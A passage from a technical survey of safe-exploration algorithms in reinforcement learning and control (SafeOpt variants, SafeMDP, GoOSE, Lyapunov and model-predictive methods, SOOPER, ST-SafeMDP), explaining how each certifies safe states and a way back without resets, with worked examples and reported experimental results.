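- The state contains everything that affects what happens next. If a motor is overheating and the state doesn't include its temperature, a backup that worked from the same position yesterday may fail today.
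- Safety depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on total wear doesn't qualify, because the parts of a run before and after the switch could each be acceptable while their sum is not.

Even then, GoSafeOpt may miss the best controller. A run with that controller might pass through states that have no backup yet, and GoSafeOpt would interrupt it even though it would have ended well. Baumann and colleagues therefore guarantee that GoSafe finds the best controller only if that controller's run stays inside the region that the backups can eventually cover.

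GoSafe and GoSafeOpt replace part of SafeOpt's implicit assumption of a reset with an explicit check, within a run, that a safe controller can take over. They still need a reset between runs, because both look for the best controller from a fixed starting state, and GoSafeOpt's theorem assumes that every run begins there. A backup controller can keep a robot arm from hitting a wall, but someone still has to move the arm back to the start. Sukhija and colleagues describe an extension to varying starting states, but the seed settings must then be safe from all of them.

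## How does SafeMDP make sure of a way back?

A rover on Mars can't count on a reset between trials. SafeMDP (Turchetta et al., 2016) keeps SafeOpt's way of judging unvisited places and also checks that the agent can reach each place safely and come back.

SafeMDP assumes finitely many states and a known function $f(s,a)$ that gives the single state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent doesn't know the safety value $g(s)$, which must stay at or above the threshold $h$ in every state it passes through. Moldovan and Abbeel had treated the transitions as uncertain, which made even checking a plan NP-hard. When the agent knows the transitions, it can look for a way back with ordinary graph search, and the only uncertainty is which states are safe.

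### Three operators

Turchetta and colleagues first define which states an algorithm could explore at best. They use three operators, each of which adds states to a set $S$ of states already known to be safe.

The first, $R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)$, is SafeOpt's certification rule. It adds the states that the agent could classify as safe after measuring $g$ on $S$ to within $\varepsilon$.

The second adds the states that the agent can reach from $S$ in one step:

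$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = f(s',a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a\}.$$

The third involves two sets, a home set $\bar S$ and a set $S$ of states that the agent may cross on the way there. It adds the states in $S$ from which one step leads home:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S) = \bar S \cup \{s \in S : f(s,a) \in \bar S \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

Most routes home take more than one step, so SafeMDP applies the third operator repeatedly, using each result as the next home set. The second application adds the states that are two steps away, and so on. The result stops changing after at most as many repetitions as there are states. The limit, $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S)$, contains every state with a route home through $S$, of any length.

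A state that the agent may visit must pass all three tests:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(S) \,\cap\, \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),\, S\big).$$

In the last term, the return path may cross any state that the agent can classify as safe, including states it has never visited. Applying $R_\varepsilon$ repeatedly, starting from the seed set $S_0$, until the set stops changing gives the safely reachable set, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

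One of the conference's reviewers asked Turchetta and colleagues why the agent needs a way back if every state it visits is safe. Part of the answer is that the only action available in a safe state may lead to an unsafe one. But to avoid that, the agent only needs to be able to keep moving safely forever, for example by driving in circles on the floor of a crater. Requiring a way back is a stronger condition, which also lets the agent keep exploring. A rover that can't leave a crater can't measure anything outside it, so it will never finish the map.

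### What happens in each round

The operators use the true values of $g$, which the agent doesn't have. SafeMDP works with the GP's intervals instead and keeps two sets. $S_t$ holds the states it has certified as meeting the threshold, and $\hat S_t$ holds the states that are open to the agent as destinations. Each round goes as follows:

1. SafeMDP updates the interval for every state and keeps the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, as SafeOpt does. This gives a lower end $\ell_t(s)$ and an upper end $u_t(s)$.
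2. It certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ that was open in the previous round satisfies $\ell_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$.
3. It opens a certified state if the agent can reach it in one step from a previously open state and can get back to a previously open state by a route through $S_t$.
4. It lists the expanders, the open states where a measurement as high as $u_t$ would certify at least one new state.
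5. It sends the agent to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest path through $S_t$, and takes a noisy measurement there.

The run ends when no expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$. SafeOpt also tries decisions that might have the highest value, but SafeMDP has no reward to maximize and explores only to complete the map.

### A drop that depends on an unvisited square

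A map of five squares shows how the two sets differ. A, B and C lie in a row, one metre apart, and the rover can drive between neighbours in both directions. It can also drop from C to D, one metre south. D leads only to E, which is one metre south of A, and E leads only to A.

The safety value is the firmness of the ground, with a threshold of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 per metre. The seed set is A, B and C. The lower ends in the table are made up, but the two sets follow from them by the rules above.

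| Round | Lower ends at A, B, C | Certified ($S_t$) | Open ($\hat S_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before any measurement | 0, 0, 0 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2, after a measurement at C | 0.2, 0.6, 1.3 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| 3, after a measurement at A | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| 4, with no new measurement | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |

In round 2, SafeMDP certifies D from C, since $1.3 - 1 = 0.3$. The rover could drive to D and arrive safely, but D's only exit is E, and SafeMDP has too little data to certify E. It therefore doesn't allow the rover into D yet. A is an expander because a good measurement there could certify E, so the rover goes to A next.

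The measurement raises A's lower end to 1.1, which is enough to certify E, one metre away. D now has a certified way back, through E to A, so SafeMDP opens D. The rover has never been to E, because it can only get there from D. SafeMDP opens E a round later, once D counts as a place from which to reach it.

(Taken literally, the published stopping rule would end this run in round 3, because no uncertified square is left to learn about, and E would never open. The proof of completeness assumes that the rounds continue. Recomputing the two sets once more is enough to fix this.)

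SafeMDP therefore infers that the way back is safe from a measurement made somewhere else. Suppose the true Lipschitz constant is 2 instead of 1. A value of 1.1 at A then guarantees firm ground only within 0.55 metres, and the value at E could be as low as −0.9. The rover would drop to D, find it firm as predicted, and have no move left except one into soft ground. In SafeOpt, a false certificate causes damage in the trial that relies on it, whereas here the damage can come from a square that the rover planned to cross only on the way home.

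The rule can also keep safe ground closed forever. Suppose E were close to D but too far from A, B and C for any measurement there to certify it. A measurement at D would show whether E is safe, but the rule doesn't allow a visit to D until E is certified. Both squares would stay closed however firm they were. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the safely reachable set also excludes them.

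### A safe path between any two open states

SafeMDP requires more of its seed set than SafeOpt did. The set must contain at least one state, and every state in it must meet the threshold. The agent must also be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the set. A single state is enough if it has an action that stays put. A seed set of C and D would not qualify before E has a certificate, because the rover could follow the list from C to D and then have no certified way out.

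SafeOpt's seeds could lie anywhere, because the next trial could start from any of them. Turchetta and colleagues start from SafeMDP's extra condition to prove Lemma 2, which states that at every stage the agent can travel between any two open states without leaving $S_t$.

The proof works backward through the rounds. Each open state has a certified route to some state that was open one round earlier. That state has a route to one that was open the round before that, and so on back to the seed set. The reachability test gives a similar chain from the seed set to any open state. The agent can therefore get from one open state to another by driving back to the seed set, crossing it, and driving out again. A shorter path often exists, and the algorithm looks for it.

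The argument also requires that the sets never shrink, because otherwise an earlier link in the chain could be lost. SafeMDP ensures this the same way SafeOpt does, by intersecting each new confidence interval with the earlier ones.

The main theorem combines this lemma with SafeOpt's assumptions about the Lipschitz constant, the norm bound and the noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, every state along the agent's whole path satisfies $g(s) \ge h$. With the same probability, there is also a round $t_0 \le t^*$ by which

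$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0) \;\subseteq\; \hat S_{t_0} \;\subseteq\; \bar R_0(S_0).$$

The first inclusion means that SafeMDP lets the agent visit every state in the safely reachable set for accuracy $\varepsilon$. The second means that it lets the agent visit only states that perfect measurements would also allow. Turchetta and colleagues believed this was the first guarantee of full exploration in MDPs with a safety constraint.

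The main addition to SafeOpt's proof concerns whole routes. SafeOpt's certified set grows as soon as a single new decision passes the test, whereas in SafeMDP, D joins the set only when it and every square on its way back have passed. Turchetta and colleagues therefore show that once the expanders' intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$, every state that the first operator would add has a certificate. Any return route that the benchmark relies on is then certified from end to end.

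The waiting time $t^*$ follows SafeOpt's formula, with $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ in place of $|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1$. It counts only measurements, not the time the rover spends driving. The reviewer who had asked about the way back also worried that the rover might shuttle between two distant ends of the map. This can happen because step 5 depends only on uncertainty, not distance. But a shortest path never visits a state twice, so each trip takes fewer moves than there are states, and the total number of moves is still finite.

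### The map that the proof takes for granted

Nothing in the theorem allows for a mistake about $f$. The failure probability $\delta$ covers only the intervals for $g$.

The proof uses the known map in three places. First, the third operator checks whether $f(s,a)$ lies in the home set, which an agent can't compute without knowing where the action leads. Second, the proof turns each return route into a list of actions, which works because the same list always produces the same states. If a wheel slips one time in ten on the way from D to E, the list "D to E, E to A" may leave the rover in an uncertified state. Third, the safety claim covers the whole drive because the rover passes through exactly the states on its planned path.

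Turchetta and colleagues accept that real environments don't always behave so predictably, and they account for this by putting what the agent doesn't know about the world into the safety function. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues no longer assumed that the agent knows the map, but still assumed that actions have fixed outcomes.

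### A hill and a crater on Mars

In the Mars experiment, the safety function accounts for the unknown terrain. The movement model treats Mars as flat, so each of the four moves always takes the rover to the neighbouring square. Whether a move is safe depends on the heights of the two squares, which the rover doesn't know in advance.

Safety then depends on the action as well as the state. Turchetta and colleagues handle this by adding an artificial state for each action. To drive north, the rover first enters the state "driving north from here", which leads only to the next square. The safety value is assigned to that artificial state, so the algorithm needs no changes.

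They took the rover's steepest possible climb to be 30 degrees and set the threshold at 25 degrees to be cautious. On squares one metre wide, that allows a climb of up to 47 cm. Only climbing counts, so the rover may drive down a 60 cm step that it may not drive back up. (Moldovan and Abbeel had assumed a much lower climbing limit for the same rover, on much larger squares, so the results of the two experiments aren't comparable.)

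The test area measured 120 by 70 metres. The rover started on fairly level ground near the middle of the top edge, with a hill too steep to climb in the top right corner and a crater it could enter but not leave in the bottom right. Each version of the algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.

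The version without the return condition got stuck, and the version without the safety threshold attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted one after exploring a little.

The operators explain both failures. The threshold applies to only one move at a time, and every move down into the crater is safe by itself. With only the return operator, the rover's route home can pass through any square on the map, so the operator excludes nothing on a map where Mars is flat.

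Another version kept both conditions but ignored the expanders, and always measured the most uncertain safe move. It was safe, but in the same number of iterations it covered only a small part of the area. Many of its measurements must have gone to places where even a very good result would not have expanded the known safe area.

The experiment departed from the theorem in two ways. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 instead of using the growing value the theorem requires. They also certified moves from the current GP intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones. A low measurement can then remove a certificate, so the sets may shrink, and the proof that a safe path always exists no longer applies. The rover still stayed safe, but with settings the researchers had tuned.

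### Exploring for a reward

The reviewers also complained that the experiment included no comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) included one in its tests of a new algorithm. That algorithm uses SafeMDP's conditions to decide where the agent may go, but it chooses among those places according to a reward that the agent also has to learn.

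The algorithm sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain, then plans twice. One plan assumes that every uncertain state is safe, and the other that every uncertain state is unsafe. This gives an optimistic value $\hat J$ and a pessimistic value $\bar J$ for each possible next state. The agent moves to the safe state with the highest

$$\eta \hat J + (1-\eta)\bar J,$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the optimistic plan gets.

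Suppose one direction leads to a known reward of 4, and the other to uncertain ground with a reward of 10 beyond it. The first is worth 4 under both plans. The second is worth 10 if the ground turns out to be safe and 0 if not. At $\eta = 0.5$, the value Wachi and colleagues used, the uncertain direction scores 5, so the rover goes to take a closer look. At $\eta = 0.3$ it scores 3, so the rover heads for the known reward.

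They compared the methods on 100 random grids of 30 by 30 squares and on two pieces of Martian terrain. The first piece was a 40 by 30 metre area like the one in SafeMDP's experiment. The second was 1.75 km square, around Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. Each cell below gives the reward collected, then the share of the map explored.

| Method | Random grids | Mars, 40 × 30 m | Holden Crater |
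|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 0.774; 7.4% | 36; 5.3% | 67; 11.8% |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740; 8.6% | 29; 5.8% | 45; 12.9% |
| SafeMDP | 0.701; 10.6% | 5; 6.7% | 0; 15.3% |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1 | 63 | 458 |

SafeMDP explored the most and earned the least everywhere, as expected, because it does not take reward into account. Wachi and colleagues' method outperformed Moldovan and Abbeel's on the random grids, but the difference was small compared with the variation between grids, which was about 0.2 for both methods. At Holden Crater, knowing in advance what was safe would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78, while also knowing where the rewards were would have raised it to 458.

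This approach gives up the guarantee of completeness. Wachi and colleagues prove that the value their agent computes approaches a mixture of the best optimistic and best pessimistic values, but not that the agent ever determines whether the uncertain states are safe. It may therefore never reach safe states that SafeMDP would have reached.

### Exploring only what the task needs

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which keeps the guarantee while avoiding most of the unnecessary exploration. GoOSE is an add-on to an existing algorithm that pursues some goal without regard for safety. That algorithm proposes a state to visit. If GoOSE has already certified the state, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements that could help certify it, until it either certifies the state or establishes that no measurement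 to accuracy $\varepsilon$ could ever do so. In the second case, GoOSE rules the state out and the algorithm proposes another.

To determine when to stop trying to reach a state, GoOSE keeps an optimistic set alongside the cautious one. The optimistic set contains every state that could still be certified if $g$ were as high as the upper ends of the intervals allow, subject to the same reachability and return conditions. Suppose that on the five-square map, measurements lower the upper ends at A, B and C so far that E can no longer be certified. E then leaves the optimistic set, and so does D, because the only way back from D is through E. If the rover's only goals are at B, GoOSE never investigates D or E.

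Before taking another measurement, GoOSE also repeats the certification step until nothing changes. If each state in a chain of $m$ states already certifies the next, GoOSE opens the whole chain in one round, while SafeMDP needs $m-1$. Repeating the step also fixes the problem with the stopping rule on the five-square map.

GoOSE has the same safety guarantee as SafeMDP, and its limit on the number of measurements has the same form, since the task may turn out to need the whole map. In practice, however, it needed fewer measurements. Turchetta and colleagues ran 64 route-finding tasks on terrain from 16 places on Mars, with $\beta_t$ fixed at 3. GoOSE found a first safe path to the goal with 30% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed, and Wachi and colleagues' method, adapted to the task, needed 38.4%. Wachi and colleagues' method did far less travelling, only 0.7% as much as SafeMDP compared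 with 12.7% for GoOSE. But it took more than five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step, and it can't guarantee that it will find a path where one exists.

These tests measured efficiency on maps where a way back always existed. GoOSE's safety limit on Mars applied to the steepness of a slope in either direction, so the rover could always reverse a permitted move. Moves were also reversible on the random grids and Holden Crater in Wachi and colleagues' tests, where safety depended on the square and every move had an opposite. SafeMDP's own Mars map and the smaller of Wachi and colleagues' two Mars maps were the only ones where the limit applied just to climbing, which allows one-way drops like the one from C to D.

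## Can a way back be certified when the dynamics are unknown, random or changing?

SafeMDP can find a way back by graph search because it assumes that the result of each action is known exactly and that safe ground stays safe. Neither assumption is reliable for a real rover. The same command may move it farther on rock than on sand, and the distance may vary from one attempt to the next. If the rover runs on solar power, a square that was sunny when it left may be dark when it returns. Researchers have dropped SafeMDP's assumptions one or two at a time, but have had to make other assumptions in their place.

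### Learning where actions lead

In place of SafeMDP's map, Bıyık and colleagues give their agent, whose actions still have fixed outcomes, two known Lipschitz constants. $L_s$ limits how far apart the same action can take the agent from two nearby states, and $L_a$ does the same for two similar actions in one state. If the agent has seen action $a'$ lead from $s'$ to $s''$, it knows that for any other state $s$ and action $a$,

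$$d\big(f(s,a),\, s''\big) \;\le\; L_s\, d(s,s') + L_a\, d(a,a').$$

Each remembered move therefore gives a circle around its end point, and the unknown outcome lies where all the circles overlap. The algorithm certifies a state if at least one action there can lead only to states in the certified set, and it repeats this until the set stops growing. The agent may take an action only if every possible outcome is in the set.

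One of their simulated tests uses a robot that jumps along a line. The ground is firm up to 3 units from the centre. Beyond that, mud shortens the jumps more and more, and from 9 units outward the robot can't move at all. $L_s$ is 3, and the seed set runs from −3 to 3. Suppose the robot has once jumped back 3 units from position 3 and landed at 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 units of 0, which is inside the seed set, so the robot can certify position 4 without having been there. (It would land at 1.5.) From position 4.5, the jump might end as far out as 4.5, so the robot can't certify that position until the certified set has grown.

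This method has no safety function and counts only being unable to get back as harm, but its guarantee has no failure probability. If the constants are right or too large, the agent never leaves the region from which it can get home. Constants that are too large only slow it down. Bıyık and colleagues don't prove that the agent eventually finds every returnable state, and in their second test, on hilly ground, none of the methods they compared had found them all after 600 actions. They also say that the guarantee would no longer be certain if the method were extended to random dynamics.

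### What randomness does to a way back

Some random failures delay the return home but don't prevent it. On the five-square map from the previous section, the rover gets home from D by driving to E and then to A. Suppose its wheels spin on one attempt in ten and leave it where it was. It can keep trying, so it still gets home with probability 1.

Now suppose each of the two moves carries a 2% chance that the rover slides into soft ground it can't leave. The rover then gets home with probability $0.98^2$, or about 0.96, and no policy can do better. "Can the rover return?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer, so somebody has to decide whether 0.96 is high enough. As on the delivery robot's direct route, the risk adds up over repeated trips.

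Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against guarantees that hold with high probability at each step separately, because a long enough run would then be certain to include a dangerous action. This is true if the agent keeps taking the same small risk, but not if its risk shrinks fast enough to keep the total small. They therefore require a return with probability 1, which allows for delays from spinning wheels but not for a 2% chance of getting stuck in soft ground.

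This requirement raises a problem because no number of successful drives can show that the chance of sliding is zero rather than tiny. Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.02$, if a slide is possible, the probability of seeing none in $n$ drives is at most $0.98^n$, which falls below 1% after 228 drives. But in that case, the testing itself would probably have caused a slide.

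### Practising where a fall does no harm

The agent has to gather its evidence somewhere else. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. Their agent receives a list of analogies. Each one identifies two similar state-action pairs, matches their outcomes, and limits how much the outcome probabilities can differ in total. The theorem assumes that every uncertified move on the way home resembles some move inside the certified set, with a difference of at most $\tau/4$. If $\tau$ is 0.02, a fall that has at least a 2% chance on the high rope has at least a 1.5% chance on the practice rope. The agent would therefore need 305 clean practice runs to be 99% sure that the chance of a fall on the high rope is below 2%, instead of the 228 it would need if the two ropes matched exactly.

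The ASE algorithm first computes an optimistic policy for earning reward, much as R-MAX does. It uses this policy only if it has certified everything the agent might encounter under it. Otherwise, it finds uncertified moves along the optimistic route and uses a second policy to practise analogous moves inside the certified set. A third policy then takes the agent back to the route.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action in a run of any length, and it falls noticeably short of the best policy confined to returnable states on at most a polynomial number of steps in the size of the problem. Roderick and colleagues prove that the certified set is always communicating, so the agent can keep exploring without being reset. The ergodicity that older theorems assumed for the whole environment therefore holds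 inside that set.

ASE's guarantee depends on many assumptions. For example, the agent must know all the rewards in advance, including which actions are immediately dangerous, and must be able to travel between any two certified states reasonably fast. The guarantee also calls for an enormous number of trials of each action. That number grows with the fourth power of a planning horizon, so a horizon of 100 steps contributes a factor of 100 million. Roderick and colleagues say they weren't trying for a tight bound, and ASE needed far fewer trials in their simulations. It never entered an unsafe state in either test. On a grid of islands surrounded by danger, R-MAX entered 5,016 unsafe states on average, and MBIE, an optimistic algorithm that ASE builds on, entered 85.

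### A controller that always leads back to the middle

The positions and speeds of a robot arm or a car vary continuously, so a way back can't be found by searching through a finite list of states. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, instead use a certificate from control theory. A controller's region of attraction is a set of states from which the controller always brings the system to a target without leaving the set. The controller therefore provides a way back from every state in the region.

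They find such a region using a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If one step of the controller lowers $v$ from every state with $v \le c$ except the target, a system that starts in any of these states converges to the target. The agent therefore has to check only single steps, not whole return journeys.

In this setting, the agent has an approximate model of the dynamics and learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process, so each predicted step has a margin of error. In a simple example, the state is a single number $x$, the target is 0 and $v(x) = x^2$.

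- From $x = 2$, the controller should bring the system to 1.6, give or take 0.3. In the worst case it lands at 1.9, and $v$ still falls from 4 to 3.61. The state passes.
- From $x = 3$, it should bring the system to 2.7, give or take 0.4. In the worst case it lands at 3.1, and $v$ rises from 9 to 9.61. The state fails.

If every state between −2 and 2 passes, all of them belong to the region. The agent may then experiment inside it, even by going uphill. An action at $x = 1$ that leads to 1.5, give or take 0.4, is allowed because the agent lands at 1.9 at worst, where the controller can take over, as GoSafe's backup settings do. As measurements narrow the margins, the algorithm also adjusts the controller to enlarge the region.

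The theorem requires a controller that already works near the target, a given Lyapunov function, known Lipschitz constants and a norm bound on the model's errors. The dynamics must be deterministic, though measurements may be noisy. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no experiment takes the system out of the true region of attraction. As in SafeMDP's theorem, the agent also eventually certifies everything that a benchmark with almost perfect measurements could certify.

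This second promise has a gap, because the agent always measures where it is most uncertain, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this rule "implicitly assumes" the agent can reach any state in the region. A controller that brings the system back to the middle doesn't help it reach a particular state near the edge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes the method as relying on manual resets at every time step. The safety promise doesn't depend on the agent being able to reach every state.

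They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first controller worked only for small deviations. After 50 measurements the certified region was much larger, and the pendulum had not fallen. This version no longer guarantees full exploration, and its fixed interval width limits the risk for each state but not for all states together.

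### Why every plan has to end somewhere safe

Many robots use model predictive control, in which they plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first part of the plan and then plan again. A plan can be safe throughout and still leave the robot with no safe plan afterwards.

Suppose the next 35 metres of road are certified for a car. The car drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. A plan to hold this speed for 3 seconds covers 30 metres, all of them certified, but leaves only 5 metres of certified road for braking.

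Now suppose that every 3-second plan must end with the car stopped on certified road. The first plan is to drive for one second and brake for two, stopping at 20 metres. After one second the car may replace it with a plan that stops at 30 metres, and after another second with one that stops at 35. If the computer fails to find a better plan, or a new measurement shows that the road ahead is bad, the car can still finish its current plan and stay where it stops.

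The general argument is by induction. A terminal safe set is a set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever. If the current safe plan ends in that set, then after one step the rest of the plan, followed by one step of that controller, is again a safe plan that ends in the set. So if a safe plan of this kind exists at the start, one exists at every later time. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The argument requires that what the agent has certified stays certified, because otherwise the rest of the old plan might no longer be safe.

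Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, combine terminal sets with SafeMDP's promise of a complete map. They still assume that the agent knows its own dynamics exactly. What they drop is the grid, so the method covers cars and drones, and the unknown part is where the obstacles are. In the basic version, each plan lasts a time $T$ and satisfies

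$$x(0) \in X_n, \qquad x(t) \in S_n \;\text{ for all } t \in [0,T], \qquad x(T) \in X_n,$$

where $S_n$ contains the states that the agent has certified after $n$ measurements, and $X_n$ is the terminal safe set. Somewhere along the way, the plan passes through a point where the agent is still uncertain by at least $\varepsilon$, and the agent takes a measurement there. The agent must also be able to travel between any two points of $X_n$ within a time $T_c$, so that it can get from the end of one plan to the start of the next. A set of certified positions where a car can stand still usually qualifies.

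With high probability, the agent never hits an obstacle, and after at most $n^*$ measurements it has explored everything it could reach and return from within time $T$, up to accuracy $\varepsilon$. This takes time at most $n^*(T+T_c)$, without a reset. SafeMDP's bound on the number of measurements grew with the number of states, but $n^*$ doesn't depend on how finely the terrain is divided.

The guarantee of full exploration doesn't cover every system. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn only counter-clockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its circle. The pendulum would have to approach the obstacle to locate it exactly, and by the time it detects the obstacle it can't turn back. Their exploration theorem excludes such systems by assumption, but their safety proof doesn't need that assumption. The algorithm would therefore still keep the pendulum safe, but it might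 leave part of the circle unexplored.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses unknown dynamics. An agent, such as a drone, learns how it moves during a single run, again without resets. As its uncertainty shrinks, it plans less cautiously and its path comes close to the best one.

### A separate guarantee for the reset

Strong gusts of wind can make a return with probability 1 impossible. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) instead let the user choose two risk levels, one for leaving the safe region and one for ending up where a reset is impossible.

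Their agent chooses among controls, each of which is a complete steering programme with a few adjustable parameters $\theta$. It doesn't know how the system responds to a control or how strong the noise is. For each control it estimates two probabilities:

$$s(\theta,t) = \Pr(\text{state is in the safe region at time } t), \qquad r(\theta,T) = \Pr(\text{state is in the reset region at time } T).$$

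The agent may run a control up to time $T$ only if its lower confidence bound on $s(\theta,t)$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every time $t$ up to $T$, and its lower confidence bound on $r(\theta,T)$ is at least $1-\xi$. It picks the permitted control it is least certain about, runs it $Q$ times and updates its estimates. To begin, it needs at least one control known to be safe and one known to end in the reset region. It also needs limits on how irregular the two probabilities can be as functions of $\theta$ and time.

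The theorem guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, that every control the agent runs meets both thresholds and that the agent's estimates are accurate for all the controls it has certified by the time it stops.

The safety half is weaker than it may sound, because it applies to each moment separately. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a run can go in ten equally likely ways, each of which leaves the safe region during a different tenth of the run. At any given moment 90% of runs are in the safe region, so the control meets the requirement, yet no run stays safe from start to finish. This can't happen if leaving the safe region means a crash from which the system never recovers, because a crashed system stays unsafe and lowers $s$ at every later moment. In that case, being safe at a given moment means having been safe throughout the run up to then.

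Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that "a mechanism (or control)" returns the system to its starting conditions after each run. The mechanism works only from inside the reset region, so the agent must first bring the system there. In their simulation, a feedback controller then steers the system to within 2.5 units of the centre, and the next run begins from a new random position near the centre. They mention chemical reactors, which operators can often reset only early in a batch, before irreversible reactions have taken place.

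The threshold $\xi$ limits the risk of each run, but the method needs many runs. For very smooth systems, the theorem requires $Q$ to grow like the cube of the number of controls tried. Ignoring constants, ten controls would need 1,000 runs each, or 10,000 in all. With $\xi = 0.1$, up to 1,000 of these could be expected to end outside the reset region, and the theorem doesn't cover how to get the system back from there. Setting $\xi$ to zero is impractical because the lower end of a confidence interval would have to reach 1 before the agent could try anything new.

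In the simulation, caution also made the learned model much less accurate across the full range of controls. Brogat-Motte and colleagues used the model to predict the safety of 1,000 controls. Its mean squared error was 0.002 without thresholds and 0.70 with both thresholds at 0.1, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. The cautious agent had seen only a small part of the range of controls, and the theorem guarantees accuracy only for the certified ones.

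### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a complete policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or old data. The true dynamics are unknown and include random noise. The policy must stay within a cost budget $d$ in every model of the dynamics that the initial knowledge allows.

At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking its preferred action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget $d$, it takes the action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, it would take an action whose estimated further cost is 3, but not one where the estimate is 5. The cautious policy is therefore the way out, but it doesn't have to lead back to any particular state, as long as it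 keeps the episode's total cost below $d$.

SOOPER trains its preferred policy in a learned simulator. A simulated episode ends as soon as the real agent would have switched to the cautious policy, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still have collected. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger the switch whenever it can collect more reward another way.

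With probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Regret compares SOOPER with the best policy that respects the budget, and both start each episode from the same distribution of states. On a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its limits in all five repetitions.

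Two features of this promise matter for irreversible harm. First, it limits only the average cost. With a budget of 10, a crash that costs 100 may happen in one episode out of twenty, because that adds only 5 to the expected cost. Second, the problem definition has the agent "reset to a new initial state" after each episode but doesn't make it responsible for getting there. With a physical car, someone or something has to return it to the start. The paper lists learning from a single run without resets as an open challenge.

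### Certificates that expire

The methods so far assume that a safe place stays safe. Near the Moon's south pole, the sunlight that a rover needs for power changes drastically over time. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, adapt SafeMDP to this problem. Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, still knows where each action leads, but the safety value $g(t,s)$ now depends on time as well as place. A second Lipschitz constant, $L_t$, limits how much it can change per time step. A state $s'$ that was open at time $t-1$ certifies a state $s$ at time $t$ if

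$$\ell_t(t-1,s') - L_s\, d(s,s') - L_t \ge h.$$

The guaranteed safety margin shrinks by another $L_t$ with each further time step. Suppose every square on a route home is at least 0.5 above the threshold now, and $L_t$ is 0.1 per step. The certificates then last for five steps. If the route takes eight, they don't cover the last three squares by the time the rover reaches them, although those squares are safe when it sets out.

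SafeMDP required a way back to the states that were open one round earlier. That no longer helps, because those states may have become unsafe by the time the rover arrives. ST-SafeMDP instead requires a move to a state that will be open at the next step. This makes the definition circular, because the open states at each step depend on those at the next. Wachi and colleagues avoid this by approximating the next step's open states as those that would still meet the threshold after the worst change that $L_t$ allows.

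This covers only the next step. The rover can be sure of a safe state to move to next, but that state may have no safe successor. The theorem therefore guarantees that a next state chosen from the certified ones is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, but not that there will always be a certified state to choose. Recursive feasibility would require a terminal set that stays safe, and the rover has no such set if every place may go dark.

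In 100 simulated runs on random grids, ST-SafeMDP had no failures, while a version that ignored time failed in 36. On real terrain data from near the lunar south pole, ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions and the version that ignored time took 17. ST-SafeMDP was also very cautious on this terrain, identifying only 24% of the safe states. Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps, for which no useful $L_t$ exists.

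The table compares the methods whose theorems this section has described. All the promises depend on the assumptions in the second column.

| Method | Knowledge assumed at the start | Dynamics allowed | Reset needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
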